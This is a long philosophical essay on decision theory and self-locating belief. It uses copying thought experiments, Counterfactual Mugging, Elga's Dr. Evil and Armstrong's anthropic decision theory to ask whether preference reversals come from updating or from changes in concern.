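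In each row of the table, p is 0.5.

| Act | Gain on this evidence (g) | Effect on the other evidence (s) | Value of the plan beforehand | Value of the act afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega on tails | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Push on learning "I am A" | −1 hour | +3 hours | +1 hour | −1 hour |
| Hide a Low card | −25¢ | +75¢ | +25¢ | −25¢ |
| Buy the ticket on hearing "high" | +$2 | $0 | +$1 | +$2 |

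Most decisions resemble the last row. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) compare choosing the best policy with choosing the best act given what one has observed, and find that the two usually agree. They argue that when the two differ, the agent that chooses a policy does better, because it can always adopt the policy of acting on its observations, while an agent that conditions on its observations can't always act as the best policy requires.

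Their blackmail example shows that the condition needs to be a little wider. A researcher has written a computer virus that will cost the researcher and an artificial stock trader at least $150 million each unless the trader pays $100 million to have it switched off. The researcher can predict the trader perfectly and will release the virus only if the trader would pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, but a trader that would refuse never sees the virus. The planned response affects how likely the trader is to receive the evidence, and this can reverse a choice just as an effect on other payoffs can.

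*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which represents decision theories as diagrams of cause and effect, finds that to act as you would ideally have committed yourself to act, you must both choose a rule for deciding and stop conditioning on what you have observed. On this account, A can't avoid the reversal by thinking about policies while still updating in the usual way. In the button case, suppose A has already ruled out being B and asks which policy is better, "push if I am A" or "don't push if I am A". It would lose an hour under the first policy and nothing under the second, so it refuses as before. Thinking about policies helps A only if it still gives weight to the possibility of being B.

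### Nesov's answer

Nesov replied to Dai that the two cases differ, because people can locate their future experience among several possible futures, but not in a single future that contains several copies of them. Before Omega tosses the coin, you know you will have one future, but not which one. You can therefore imagine each result, weigh it by its probability and, in his words, "at least shut up and calculate". Before a split, he thought, you have no such clear point of view, because "my future experience" doesn't pick out one person.

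A copy waiting for its label has the point of view that Nesov found missing. It has one future, in which it will turn out to be either A or B, and it can imagine and weigh both possibilities just as you can with the coin. When it does, it wants A to push, and learning its label then reverses this preference. The original may well be confused about what to expect, but the reversal doesn't depend on that confusion. Someone who denies that it makes sense to have credences about who one is will reject the waiting copy's calculation, and would need another account of what that copy wants.

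The view from before the coin toss is also less clear than Nesov suggested. He stipulated that you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you never actually held the earlier view, from which paying is worth $4,950. We have to construct that view, and whether it favors paying depends on which possibilities we include. One commenter invented a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose that, before you know about either being, you assign probability q to meeting No-mega and 1 − q to meeting Omega. Being a payer is then worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and being a refuser is worth q × $10,000, so you should want to be a payer only if q is below about a third.

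Nesov answered that you commit to paying only in the situation he described, not to anyone who asks. Another commenter added that once Omega has appeared, No-mega is still only speculation. But this reasoning uses the news that Omega exists while ignoring the news that the coin landed tails, and a critic in the thread asked what justifies using old beliefs instead of current ones. The button case avoids this problem because the original knows the whole procedure before it enters the machine and actually has the wish that A should push.

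Nesov's answer raises a problem that the coin analogy doesn't address. Updating explains how someone comes to reverse a settled preference, but not why a person about to be copied sometimes has no settled preference, as in the choice between two hours of torture for each copy and three hours for one. This problem doesn't arise in the mugging, where everyone can multiply dollars by probabilities.

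### Naive updating

Another commenter in the thread agreed with Dai about the mechanism but would have called it "naive updating" rather than Bayesian updating, adding that this was only a preference about terminology.

There is a good reason for the preference. A's belief is correct by Bayes's rule, and to remain half convinced that it is B, A would have to ignore the label in front of it. But the rule covers only belief. To get from "I am certainly A" to "I should refuse", A must also decide to consider only the possibilities that its evidence has left open. An agent could be certain that it is A, bet at any odds that it is A, and still push the button because that was the best policy.

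So blaming the reversal on Bayesian updating would be misleading if it suggests that A has reasoned badly about the evidence. Dai's explanation still holds, because A's preference reverses as a result of what it learned. But for A to push, the way it uses its new belief would have to change, and the commenter's phrase describes this more exactly.

The same commenter asked how timeless decision theory would handle the case. In this theory, proposed by Yudkowsky, an agent treats its choice as settling what every instance of the same decision procedure does. Someone replied that, as they understood it, an agent following the theory would not push the button, just as it would not pay Omega. A contributor to another discussion said that the agent fails to pay because it updates before it chooses. If both were right, the agent goes wrong in the two cases for the same reason, as Dai claimed.

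### Updating and restricted values

A more serious objection is that learning "I am A" doesn't make everyone refuse. If A minds B's pain as much as its own, it compares one hour of pain with three and pushes, even if it is certain that it is A. Updating reverses the choice only for someone who already cares only about "me". Dai came close to this point in a later discussion. Another contributor had suggested that people who disagree about such cases differ in whether they value all their copies or only the one they find themselves to be. Dai thought this was a fair point that seemed to explain why many people find updateless theories counterintuitive, though he denied that the dispute was merely about words.

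In the mugging, the restriction is to the actual world. *Disentangling four motivations* describes an agent who cares about what happens in other worlds too. After hearing "tails", this agent still gives weight to the person who would have heard "heads", so it may pay the $100 without forgetting what it has learned. The post also describes a limit to this concern. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, and asks you for money because the digit is even. The digit is odd in no possible world, and the post calls it nonsensical to care about what you would have received in such a world.

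Generosity would prevent the reversal in the button case but not in the mugging. If A were generous, A would push the button, because B is a real person who would otherwise suffer for three hours. But someone who intends to give everything they own to a hospital would still have reason to refuse Omega after the coin lands tails, because paying would leave the hospital $100 poorer and help nobody who exists. This difference weakens Dai's analogy, and it makes A's refusal look more like a fact about A's values than the refusal to pay Omega does.

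Dai can reply that a restriction that was there all along doesn't explain a change. A forest can be dry for months, but the fire starts when someone drops a match. If the agent always cared only about itself, or only about the actual world, what changed was its belief about who it was or which world was actual.

In the mugging, the agent's concern doesn't have to narrow for its choice to change, as a symmetric version shows. In this version, proposed independently by Chris Leong and cousin_it, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who pays on both results ends up with $9,900 in either case. Someone who considers only the actual result refuses, because the $100 buys nothing there, and ends up with nothing in either case. Before the toss, wanting money in whichever world turns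 out to be real is enough reason to pay, without any concern for a person in another world. You want the same thing after the toss, but you reverse your choice if you condition on the result and then consider only what your $100 can buy.

In the button case, whether updating explains the change depends on why the original wanted A to push. If the original cared only about the body that walked in, which might become either copy, its reason was selfish from the beginning, and learning "I am A" is enough to reverse its preference. If it wanted A to push because both copies mattered, a selfish A has lost that reason, and learning "I am A" doesn't explain the loss.

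## What changes before a copy learns which one it is

If a selfish A no longer has the original's concern for both copies, it may have lost that concern at the split, before anyone told it that it was A. To check this, we can look at the two copies when they are awake in identical rooms and neither has been told which one it is. Each copy's belief has already changed from "I am the person about to be copied" to "I am one of two copies".

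### Is this change conditioning?

Before the split, the original was certain that nobody had copied it yet, so its credence in "I am one of two copies" was 0. Conditioning can't raise a credence from 0, so strictly speaking, any credence a copy now gives that possibility did not come from conditioning.

The same problem arises whenever time passes. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, considers someone watching a clock that she knows to be accurate. When it shows noon, her credence that it is 12:01 is 0. A minute later she should be certain that it is 12:01, but to condition on what she now sees, she would have to divide by her earlier credence in it, which was also 0. She made no mistake at noon, since her belief about the time was true then and became false only because time passed.

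In *How to change one's mind*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes two kinds of rational belief change. In the first, we learn something new about our present situation and update by conditioning. In the second, our situation changes and we adjust our beliefs to it. Moving from "about to be copied" to "one of two copies" is a change of the second kind.

So Dai's appeal to Bayesian updating strictly covers only the label, not the split. The split could still leave a copy's values unchanged, just as the woman watching the clock adjusts her beliefs every minute without wanting anything different. We need a rule for such adjustments before we can tell whether they could change a copy's choice.

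### Dividing credence between copies

*Belief update across fission* (Schwarz, 2015) proposes a rule for how beliefs should change when a person is copied. In its main example, Fred lives on a planet called Sunday with two moons, Monday and Tuesday. While he sleeps, a machine will scan and destroy his body and send a signal to both moons, where other machines will rebuild him. Schwarz leaves open whether Fred survives this and asks what the two people who wake up, Fred's successors, should believe, given what Fred believed. An engineer designing intelligent amoebae that regularly divide would face the same question.

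Under Schwarz's rule, you first move your credence in each possibility to whatever it leads to next, and then condition on your new evidence. Suppose you divide your credence 5:4:1 among three possibilities, and each leads to one successor. Your new credence is also 5:4:1, and if you then learn something that rules out the third successor, it becomes 5:4. When a possibility leads to two successors, they share its credence, because "you can't bequeath more than you own". Fred is certain that machines will rebuild him on both moons, so each successor should have a credence of 0.5 that he is on Monday and 0.5 that he is on Tuesday. Schwarz allows an uneven division if one successor has a better claim to continue the original, but he finds an even division plausible for Fred.

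Some philosophers think Fred can already wonder on Sunday which moon he will wake up on. Schwarz thinks Fred has nothing to be uncertain about, since he knows he will have a successor on each. But Schwarz shows that Fred's successors end up with the same beliefs even if we divide Fred's credence between "I will wake on Monday" and "I will wake on Tuesday" before the split.

Meacham starts from a different idea, that you should believe whatever your predecessor believed would be true of its successor. After an expected split, this gives each copy a credence of 1 that it is the first copy and 1 that it is the second. These add up to 2, so Meacham considers two ways to rescale them. The local rule rescales within each possible world (a complete way things might be). The global rule rescales across all possible worlds at once. The table applies the three rules to a split that is certain to happen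 and to one that depends on a fair coin toss.

| Rule | Certain split: first copy, second copy | Coin decides: heads and no split, tails and first copy, tails and second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Meacham, local | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Meacham, global | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Under the global rule, going through the procedure could change a choice without any label or any change of values. Suppose you own a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Before you go to sleep, it is worth 50 cents to you, and you would refuse to sell it for 40. When you wake up, it is worth about 33 cents to you, and you would sell it for 40, even though you have seen nothing you didn't expect. Meacham rejects the global rule because he thinks a good rule can't move your beliefs about the world in the same direction no matter what you learn.

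Schwarz finds a similar fault in the local rule. Suppose you might be any of three people in one universe, with a credence of 1/3 for each, and only the one on planet X is about to split. After the split, the local rule gives each of the four people a credence of 1/4, so your credence that you are on planet X rises from 1/3 to 1/2 just because the person there was copied. Schwarz's rule gives each of the two copies on X a credence of 1/6, so your credence that you are there stays at 1/3.

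These disagreements don't arise in the button case, because the original knows that the machine will make exactly two copies. All three rules give a waiting copy the credence of 0.5 used in the timing argument, so adjusting to the split doesn't make the copy want A to refuse.

Schwarz also raises an objection to his own rule. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Fred is rebuilt on both moons (tails) or only on Monday (heads). On Sunday he accepts a bet that pays $10 on tails and costs $9 on heads. Each successor is still undecided about the coin, so he accepts a bet that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the two bets together lose $1. If it lands tails, both successors take the second bet, and the total loss is $4. Schwarz compares this to a group of separate people who each take a bet that is good for them but lose money as a group. He concludes that their beliefs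 aren't at fault.

That seems right, because a successor could keep the same beliefs and still refuse the bet. If it counted both successors' losses and assumed that, on tails, the other would make the same choice, it would value the bet at 0.5 × $8 − 0.5 × $14 = −$3.

### Dr. Evil's duplicate

Learning that they have a duplicate can change a person's choice by changing only what they believe. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Adam Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, who is in a replica of the battlestation reading the same message. If Dup performs the actions of surrendering within the next ten minutes, the Force will treat Dup well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false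 or misleading messages.

Elga argues that once Dr. Evil has read the message, he should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender. Suppose Dr. Evil would lose 10 units by giving up his plan and Dup would lose 100 by being tortured. Surrendering then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5, since Dup has no real battlestation to lose, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 = 50. Before the message, Dr. Evil was certain who he was, so surrendering would have lost him 10 units and gained him nothing.

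Dr. Evil surrenders because he is afraid that he is the duplicate, not because he has started to care about the duplicate. The message changes his choice. If the Force had made the duplicate and told neither of them, both would have carried on as before. If it had sent a false message and Dr. Evil had believed it, he would have had the same reason to surrender, even though nobody had copied him.

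Elga supports equal credence with a principle that applies only to people in the same possible world who can't tell their situations apart from the inside. You don't have to take seriously the idea that you are a brain in a vat just because such a brain could have your experiences. But if you know that someone has made a duplicate with your experiences, Elga thinks you should give equal credence to being the original and being the duplicate.

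His argument for the principle uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They duplicate him whichever way it lands, and both people wake up unable to tell which one they are. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

- His credence in heads should be 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
- It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the researchers would have duplicated him either way.
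- It should also be 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Equal credence follows from these by arithmetic. The ratio of "heads and Al" to "tails and Al" must equal the ratio of "heads and Al" to "tails and duplicate", so the two tails possibilities must have the same credence. Tails has 90% in total, so each gets 45%. "Heads and Al" must then be 5%, to make heads 10% likely given that he is Al, and "heads and duplicate" gets the remaining 5%. His credence that he is Al is therefore 5% plus 45%, or 50%.

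Elga defends the third claim, the controversial one, with a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin landed heads and only the duplicate if it landed tails, and put the other into a coma. Whoever wakes up knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga thinks this person has neither gained nor lost any information about the coin since the night before, so his credence in heads should still be 10%.

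Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that Elga's argument is circular, because his treatment of the coma case relies on an assertion that can be justified only by assuming equal credence from the start. Suppose someone in Al's position would be 90% confident of being Al. His credence would be 0.9 × 10% = 9% in "heads and Al" and 0.1 × 90% = 9% in "tails and duplicate". If he learned that one of these was true, his credence in heads should rise to 50%. Only someone who already thinks he is equally likely to be either person gets Elga's 10%.

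Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that indifference principles usually rest on confusing uncertainty with risk. Having no idea which of two people you are is different from knowing that the odds are even. But with the figures above, Dr. Evil should surrender if his credence that he is Dup is more than 1 in 11, so his choice doesn't require even odds.

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, gives a reason to keep it lower than that. He imagines that you spend a week building a duplicate of your own brain in a vat and activate it on Friday. He grants that your evidence on Friday fits being the duplicate just as well as being yourself. He still thinks you should remain confident that you are an ordinary person, because you were rightly confident on Monday and everything since then has gone as you expected.

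He points out what could happen if being copied made you unsure which one you were. Suppose you pay 90 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if you ever went to school, and then duplicate your whole body. Afterwards, you might be the duplicate, who never went to school, so you would sell the ticket back for 60 cents and lose 30. Or suppose you feared that a lump in your neck was cancer. You could have someone make 100 copies of you, all with harmless lumps, and become confident that yours was harmless too.

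By the same reasoning, Dr. Evil should remain confident that he is Dr. Evil and refuse to surrender. Dup would reason the same way from the same apparent memories, so he would also refuse, and the Force would torture him. This fits Schwarz's treatment of Fred, because Fred has two successors with equal claims to continue his beliefs, whereas Dr. Evil goes on living while someone builds a duplicate elsewhere.

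The dispute could matter to the button case if the machine leaves the original body intact and builds a second one beside it. A waiting copy that followed Schwarz's advice might be sure it was the original. But the labels are random, so its credence that it was A would still be 0.5. The timing argument therefore doesn't depend on Elga's principle.

### Give or keep

Preferences can also reverse without a label. In a comment under his 2011 LessWrong post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai imagined that you are about to be copied and that one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, a selfish person would want the copy to choose the 2 units, but the copy, if it is also selfish, will take the 1. As in the button case, only one copy has a choice.

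We can remove that difference by putting both copies in identical rooms and giving them the same choice at the same time. Dai's comment does not include this symmetric version or the calculations below.

| | The other copy gives | The other copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| This copy gives | 2 for each | 0 for this copy, 3 for the other |
| This copy keeps | 3 for this copy, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

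The original wants both copies to give, because each then gets 2 units instead of 1. Here its preference is the same whether it cares about the total or the average. But a selfish copy may treat the other's choice as fixed. Keeping then earns it 3 units instead of 2 if the other gives, and 1 instead of 0 if the other keeps, so it keeps. The other copy reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 unit each.

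Neither copy has learned whether it is A or B, and learning this wouldn't help, since A and B are in the same position. The preference seems to have reversed at the split itself, as the copying view predicts.

However, the copy's wishes have changed less than its behaviour. Suppose we ask a selfish copy, still waiting for its label, whether it wants A to give. If it is A, it loses 1 unit, and if it is B, it gains 2, so on average it gains 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The calculation for B is the same. The copy therefore hopes, as the original did, that A and B will each give, although it knows that it is one of them and intends to keep. It differs from the original only when it thinks of the choice as its own.

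It also has a good reason not to treat the other's choice as fixed. The two copies have the same memories and the same character, and they are looking at the same room, so whatever reasoning persuades one will probably persuade the other. Let r be the probability that the other copy chooses as this one does. Then the expected results for this copy are

giving: 2 × r

keeping: 1 × r + 3 × (1 − r) = 3 − 2r.

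Giving is better when r is above 0.75. If the copies are certain to choose alike, giving earns 2 and keeping earns 1, so a completely selfish copy that takes this into account will give.

A copy that cared about both of them would give even if it treated the other's choice as fixed, because it would lose 1 unit and the other would gain 2. So a copy keeps only if it is selfish and either ignores the correlation or thinks it is weak. The split could still make copies selfish, as the copying view predicts, but selfishness alone doesn't produce the reversal when the copies are sure to choose alike.

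A copy's values could also change only when it sees its label. In the post itself, Dai describes an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Two such agents in identical rooms have observed the same things, so each would still care about the other and would give. They would stop caring about each other when they saw their labels.

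### One person and a covered coin

We can test whether the reversal requires copying by giving the same payoffs to one person. A predictor works out what you would do if a fair coin landed heads and if it landed tails. Someone then tosses the coin and covers it. Without looking, you choose to keep, which earns you 1 unit, or to give, which earns you nothing directly. The predictor adds 2 units if it predicted that you would give if the coin landed the other way. This resembles the symmetric version of Counterfactual Mugging, except that you don't see the coin.

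| | Predictor expected you to give on the other side of the coin | Predictor expected you to keep |
|---|---|---|
| You give | 2 | 0 |
| You keep | 3 | 1 |

Since you can't see the coin, you will do the same thing whichever way it landed. If the predictor is reliable, people who give earn 2 and people who keep earn 1, so before it makes its prediction, you want to be someone who gives. Afterward, you may reason that whether you get the 2 units is already settled, and that keeping will earn you 1 more either way. If so, you keep, and your preference has reversed.

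The reversal comes from treating a correlated choice as fixed. Someone who expects the prediction to match their choice will give both before and after the prediction. Your values didn't cause the reversal, because there is only one of you and you wanted as many units for yourself as you could get at both times. Conditioning didn't cause it either, because you knew the whole procedure in advance, the coin is still covered, and you haven't ruled anything out. You have adjusted your beliefs to the passing of time, like the woman with the clock, but this doesn't force you to keep.

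People who keep can argue that their choice won't affect the prediction, just as copies can argue that theirs won't affect what happens in the other room. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason, but it produces the reversal in both cases. If the predictor is right with probability r, giving earns 2r and keeping earns 3 − 2r, so giving earns more only when r is above 75%, the same threshold as with the copies.

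The symmetric case therefore doesn't support the copying view in the way it seemed to, at least for copies that are nearly certain to choose alike. It doesn't support the updating view either, because the preference reverses without anyone conditioning on anything. Dai's explanation still holds for the button case, but it doesn't explain every preference that reverses after a split.

When the correlation is weaker, the copies' case differs from the predictor's. Suppose the copies have lived in different cities for a week before they choose, and the probability that they will choose alike has fallen to 60%. A selfish copy that allows for the correlation expects 1.2 units from giving and 1.8 from keeping, so it keeps. The original would still have wanted both to give. With a predictor that is right 60% of the time, keeping has the higher expected value both before and after the prediction.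 The cases differ because a copy that gives sends the 2 units to the other copy. A selfish copy doesn't count those units, but the original did, either because it cared about both copies or because it might turn out to be the one that received them.

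## When a change of concern and a change of belief give the same choices

The original may want A to push the button because it cares about both copies, or selfishly, because it could turn out to be either one. After the copies learn their labels, A refuses if it has always been selfish and is now certain that it is A, or if it used to care about both copies and has just stopped caring about B. Dai describes an agent that narrows its concern in this second way: it stops caring about anyone who has not observed what it has. Its choices are very hard to tell apart from those of an agent that conditions on its observations.

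### An agent whose concern narrows

Dai introduced this agent, one of three designs he considered, in *Where do selfish values come from?* to help explain why people care about themselves more than about others. He thought this needed explaining because a newborn's brain doesn't contain a detailed description of its owner. After a few years, probably nobody else has made all of the agent's observations, so it has become selfish without ever having a description of itself.

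Dai's agent is a variant of an updateless agent, so it does not revise its probabilities for how the world might be. After hearing that a fair coin landed tails, it still assigns 0.5 each to heads and tails. But it no longer cares what happens to the person who would have heard "heads", so it refuses to pay Omega in Counterfactual Mugging, just as an agent that had conditioned on tails would.

Dai described the agent only in words. The formula below and the comparison with conditioning are additions to his description.

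Let P(w) be the probability that the agent gives to a possible world w before it has observed anything. Let c(i, w) be the care weight of person i in that world, and let u(a, i, w) be how well that person fares there if the agent does act a. After evidence E, the value of the act is

Value(a, E) = Σ_w P(w) × Σ_i c(i, w) × u(a, i, w),

where the second sum includes only the people in w who have E. New evidence never alters a weight. It only shortens the list of people in the second sum.

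Now take a selfish agent that does condition. Suppose its credence that it is person i in world w is proportional to P(w) × c(i, w). When it learns E, it drops everyone who lacks E and rescales the rest. If T is the sum of P(w) × c(i, w) over the people who remain, its expected utility for act a is

Σ_w Σ_i [P(w) × c(i, w) ÷ T] × u(a, i, w) = Value(a, E) ÷ T.

T depends on the evidence but not on the act. Dividing every act's value by the same positive number cannot change the order of the acts, so the two agents always rank them the same way.

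In the button case, each copy has a weight of 1. During the hour of waiting, the agent whose concern narrows still cares about both copies, so it values pushing at −1 and refusing at −3. For the agent that conditions, T is 2, so the values are −0.5 and −1.5. Both agents want A to push. Once the label arrives, T is 1, and both agents value pushing at −1 and refusing at 0.

Asking the agents for their beliefs and paying them for accurate answers would not distinguish them either. The agent whose concern narrows still gives heads a probability of 0.5 after hearing "tails", but it will claim to be certain of tails because that answer earns money for the only people it still cares about, those who heard "tails".

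The equivalence covers only what happens to people. Suppose Omega's $100 and $10,000 are for planting trees, and both agents value trees for their own sake. Hearing "tails" narrows the first agent's concern for people, but not its concern for the trees that Omega would have planted on heads, so it pays Omega. The second agent has conditioned on "tails" and wants as many trees as possible in the actual world, so it refuses. Choices can reveal the difference here only because what the agent does on one result of the toss affects what happens on the other.

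The button case involves only the copies' own pain, so someone who watched A refuse could not tell whether its beliefs or its concern had changed. This helps Nesov less than it may seem to, because under both explanations the change happens when A gets its label, not when the mind is split.

### The room-1 ticket

The proof assumed that the care weights stay fixed. In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) described a selfish person whose weights change. In the puzzle he was working on, a machine tosses a fair coin and then creates people. On heads it creates one person, in room 1. On tails it creates two identical people, in rooms 1 and 2, who feel no loyalty to each other. None of them can tell which room they are in. Dai asked what a selfish person would pay, on learning that she was in room 1, for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads.

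Armstrong first worked out what she would agree to before learning her room. Suppose she can commit to buying the ticket for x dollars if she is in room 1. If the coin landed heads, she gains 1 − x. If it landed tails, there is a 50% chance that she is in room 2 and won't pay, so she expects to lose x/2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so she should commit if 1 − x − x/2 is positive, which it is for any price below 2/3 of a dollar.

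Then she learns that she is in room 1. She still gains 1 − x on heads, but on tails she now loses all of x, so she will pay only up to 1/2. At a price of 60 cents, she would commit herself before learning her room and regret it afterwards.

Armstrong's explanation was that the news is "not only changing their information, but also changing their utility". Before the news, her utility in the tails world was the average of what the two people there received, but afterward her utility was whatever the person in room 1 received.

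He did not express this in care weights, so this report adds the comparison in the table. N is the number of people in a world, and the prices are the most she would pay, in dollars.

| Care weights | Heads, room 1 | Tails, room 1 | Tails, room 2 | Price before the news | Price after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1/N | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
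| Rescaled after the news | 1 | 1/2, then 1 | 1/2, then 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

With fixed weights of 1/N, a plan to buy the ticket in room 1 is worth

0.5 × 1 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × 0.5 × x = 0.5 − 0.75x,

which is positive below 2/3. The news removes the person in room 2 from the sum, but that person was never going to buy the ticket, so the price stays the same. With fixed weights of 1, the plan is worth 0.5 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x, which is positive below 1/2, and again the news makes no difference. The price drops only if she starts with weights of 1/N and then, after the news, rescales the weights within each world so that they add up to 1 again.

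So Armstrong was right that the utility of the person he described changes. Conditioning alone could not have reversed her plan, because it does so only when what an agent does after seeing one piece of evidence affects what happens given another, and nothing the person in room 1 buys affects the person in room 2. She has stopped caring about someone, as Dai's agent does, but she has also doubled the weight of the room-1 person in the tails world while leaving the heads world as it was.

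In terms of belief, she has updated within each world but kept even odds between the two. If her credences were 1/2 for being the only person on heads and 1/4 for being each of the two people on tails, conditioning on "room 1" would raise her credence in heads to 2/3, because room 1 holds the only person in the heads world but just one of the two people in the tails world.

Armstrong acknowledged that a person who breaks her commitments in this way may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves her poorer for nothing. For example, before the news, a dealer could sell her the ticket for 62 cents, on condition that the sale counts only if she is in room 1. She accepts because 62 cents is less than 2/3 of a dollar. Once she knows she is in room 1, the ticket is worth 50 cents to her, so she sells it back for 55. She has lost 7 cents whichever way the coin landed.

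A selfish person can avoid all this by keeping either set of fixed weights. The reversal in the room case is therefore a real change of concern, but selfishness does not require it.

### Two rules for self-locating credence

The two fixed weightings correspond to the two standard rules for deciding how likely you are to be one person rather than another. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist in your world, and a world does not become more probable by having more people in it. In the room case, this gives a credence of 1/2 to being the only person on heads and 1/4 to being each of the people on tails. Weights of 1/N produce the same credences.

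According to the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who might have existed, which favours worlds in proportion to how many people they contain. In the room case, each of the three possible people gets a credence of 1/3, the same as with weights of 1. Schwarz's rule and Meacham's global rule divided credence in these same two ways when a coin toss determined whether to copy someone.

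Armstrong wanted to avoid choosing between these rules. He developed anthropic decision theory to work out what identical people should do, given the ordinary probability of the coin and how they feel about one another. In his main example, the machine's owner offers to sell a coupon to everyone the machine creates. The coupon pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Because these people are identical, they will all buy it or all refuse, and he calls such decisions linked.

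If they care about their total welfare and all buy at x pounds, they lose x once on heads and gain 1 − x twice on tails, so they should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If they care about their average welfare, the gain on tails counts only once, so they should pay up to 1/2. The first group bets as if tails were twice as likely as heads, in line with the self-indication assumption, and the second as if the two were equally likely, in line with the self-sampling assumption. Yet both groups may believe that the coin is fair. Someone who pays 60 pence for the coupon might think that tails is more likely, or might just value the gains of both winners on tails.

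A well-known difficulty with the self-sampling assumption is that its answers depend on the reference class, meaning who counts as a possible "you". Armstrong found the same difficulty in caring about average welfare, where choices depend on whom the average includes. If the people in the rooms also care about outsiders, they average the gains and losses over more people, and their choices move towards those of people who care about the total. With eight outsiders, for example, the average gain on tails is 2(1 − x)/10 and the average loss on heads is x/9, so the highest acceptable price is about 64 pence instead of 50.

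For people who share a goal, Armstrong derived these prices by asking what someone would want their future copies to do. Selfish copies have conflicting goals, so he needed a further principle for them. It requires people to make the same decision in two situations that have the same possible worlds, number of people in each world, linked decisions and resulting utilities. A selfish person who buys the coupon loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails. Someone who cares about the average gets the same results, so Armstrong concluded that the selfish person should also pay up to 50 pence.

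Manfred, a commenter on the post, objected that the original principle did not specify enough. He replaced the two people in the tails world with one person in each of two tails worlds, which a second coin toss could produce. There are still three possible people, their relative chances of existing are unchanged, and each would win or lose the same amount. But someone who averages within each world should now pay up to 2/3. Armstrong answered that people who care about an average have good reason to care who shares their world, and he strengthened the principle to require the same worlds with the same number of people in each.

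This makes the principle harder to fault but less helpful about selfishness. A selfish person has no reason to care how many others share her world, so it is unclear why she should follow someone who does.

### A hundred people and one coin

Dai thought that rescaling led to absurd results even without copying. Suppose someone pulls 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed, and tells the remaining one the opposite. You hear "heads". If you are selfish, how much should you pay for a ticket that pays $1 on heads?

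If you condition on the message, you will pay up to $0.99, because your credence in heads is now 0.99. Heads and tails were equally likely before the message, and you had a 99% chance of hearing "heads" if the coin landed heads and a 1% chance if it landed tails.

Someone who rescales will pay only up to $0.50 for the ticket. If the coin lands heads, 99 people hear "heads", and their average gain from buying at price x is 1 − x. If it lands tails, one person hears "heads", and the average loss is x. These averages count equally, so the gain outweighs the loss only when x is below $0.50. The message is almost always true, but it doesn't change what the person will bet.

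Dai argued that the problem was general. People who follow this rule change their betting odds only when evidence rules out a possible world altogether. If the universe is infinite, as it appears to be, everything that can happen does happen somewhere, so evidence would rarely rule out a world, and these people would almost never update.

The objection does not count against either set of fixed weights, as a short calculation not in the thread confirms. There are 100 people whichever way the coin lands, so weights of 1/N and weights of 1 differ only by a constant factor. With either set, the value of buying the ticket after hearing "heads" is proportional to 99 × (1 − x) − x, which is positive when x is below 0.99. Dai's narrowing agent will therefore pay the same for the ticket as someone who conditions.

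Armstrong at first did not see how his theory led to $0.50. An average utilitarian, he pointed out, would divide the gains and losses among all 100 people. Buying is then worth

(1/2) × (1/100) × (−x + 99(1 − x)),

which again is positive below 0.99.

Dai replied that Armstrong had used a different rule for the rooms. He had averaged only over people who might be "me", so once the person knew she was in room 1, he left out whoever was in room 2. If he had averaged over everyone in the tails world, she would have paid 2/3 after the news instead of 1/2. If you restrict the average in the same way to people who heard "heads", the answer is $0.50.

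The two men agreed to continue in a private chat, but Armstrong left a preliminary answer in the thread. He wrote that if you average only over people who have heard "heads", you must also account for hearing it being objectively much more likely in the heads world.

This solves the problem with the hundred people. A given person hears "heads" with a probability of 0.99 in one world and 0.01 in the other, and weighting the averages by these probabilities brings the price back to $0.99. But applying the same correction to the rooms, which nobody in the thread does, undoes the reversal Armstrong described. A given person is certain to be in room 1 if the coin landed heads, but has only a 50% chance of being there if it landed tails. After the news, the ticket is then worth 0.5 × 1 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × 0.5 × x, and the price is 2/3, the same as before the news. So the best reply to Dai's objection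 also removes the main reason for believing that the news changes a selfish person's utility.

Manfred had already described a game under the same post that shows the effect of rescaling in an ordinary group. A coordinator tosses a coin and randomly picks deciders from ten people, one on heads and nine on tails. Each decider says "yea" or "nay", and all of them will give the same answer. "Nay" earns each decider $700. "Yea" earns each decider $1,000 on tails but only $100 on heads. Armstrong calculated that before the toss, a selfish member of the group expects $455 from a policy of "yea" and $350 from "nay".

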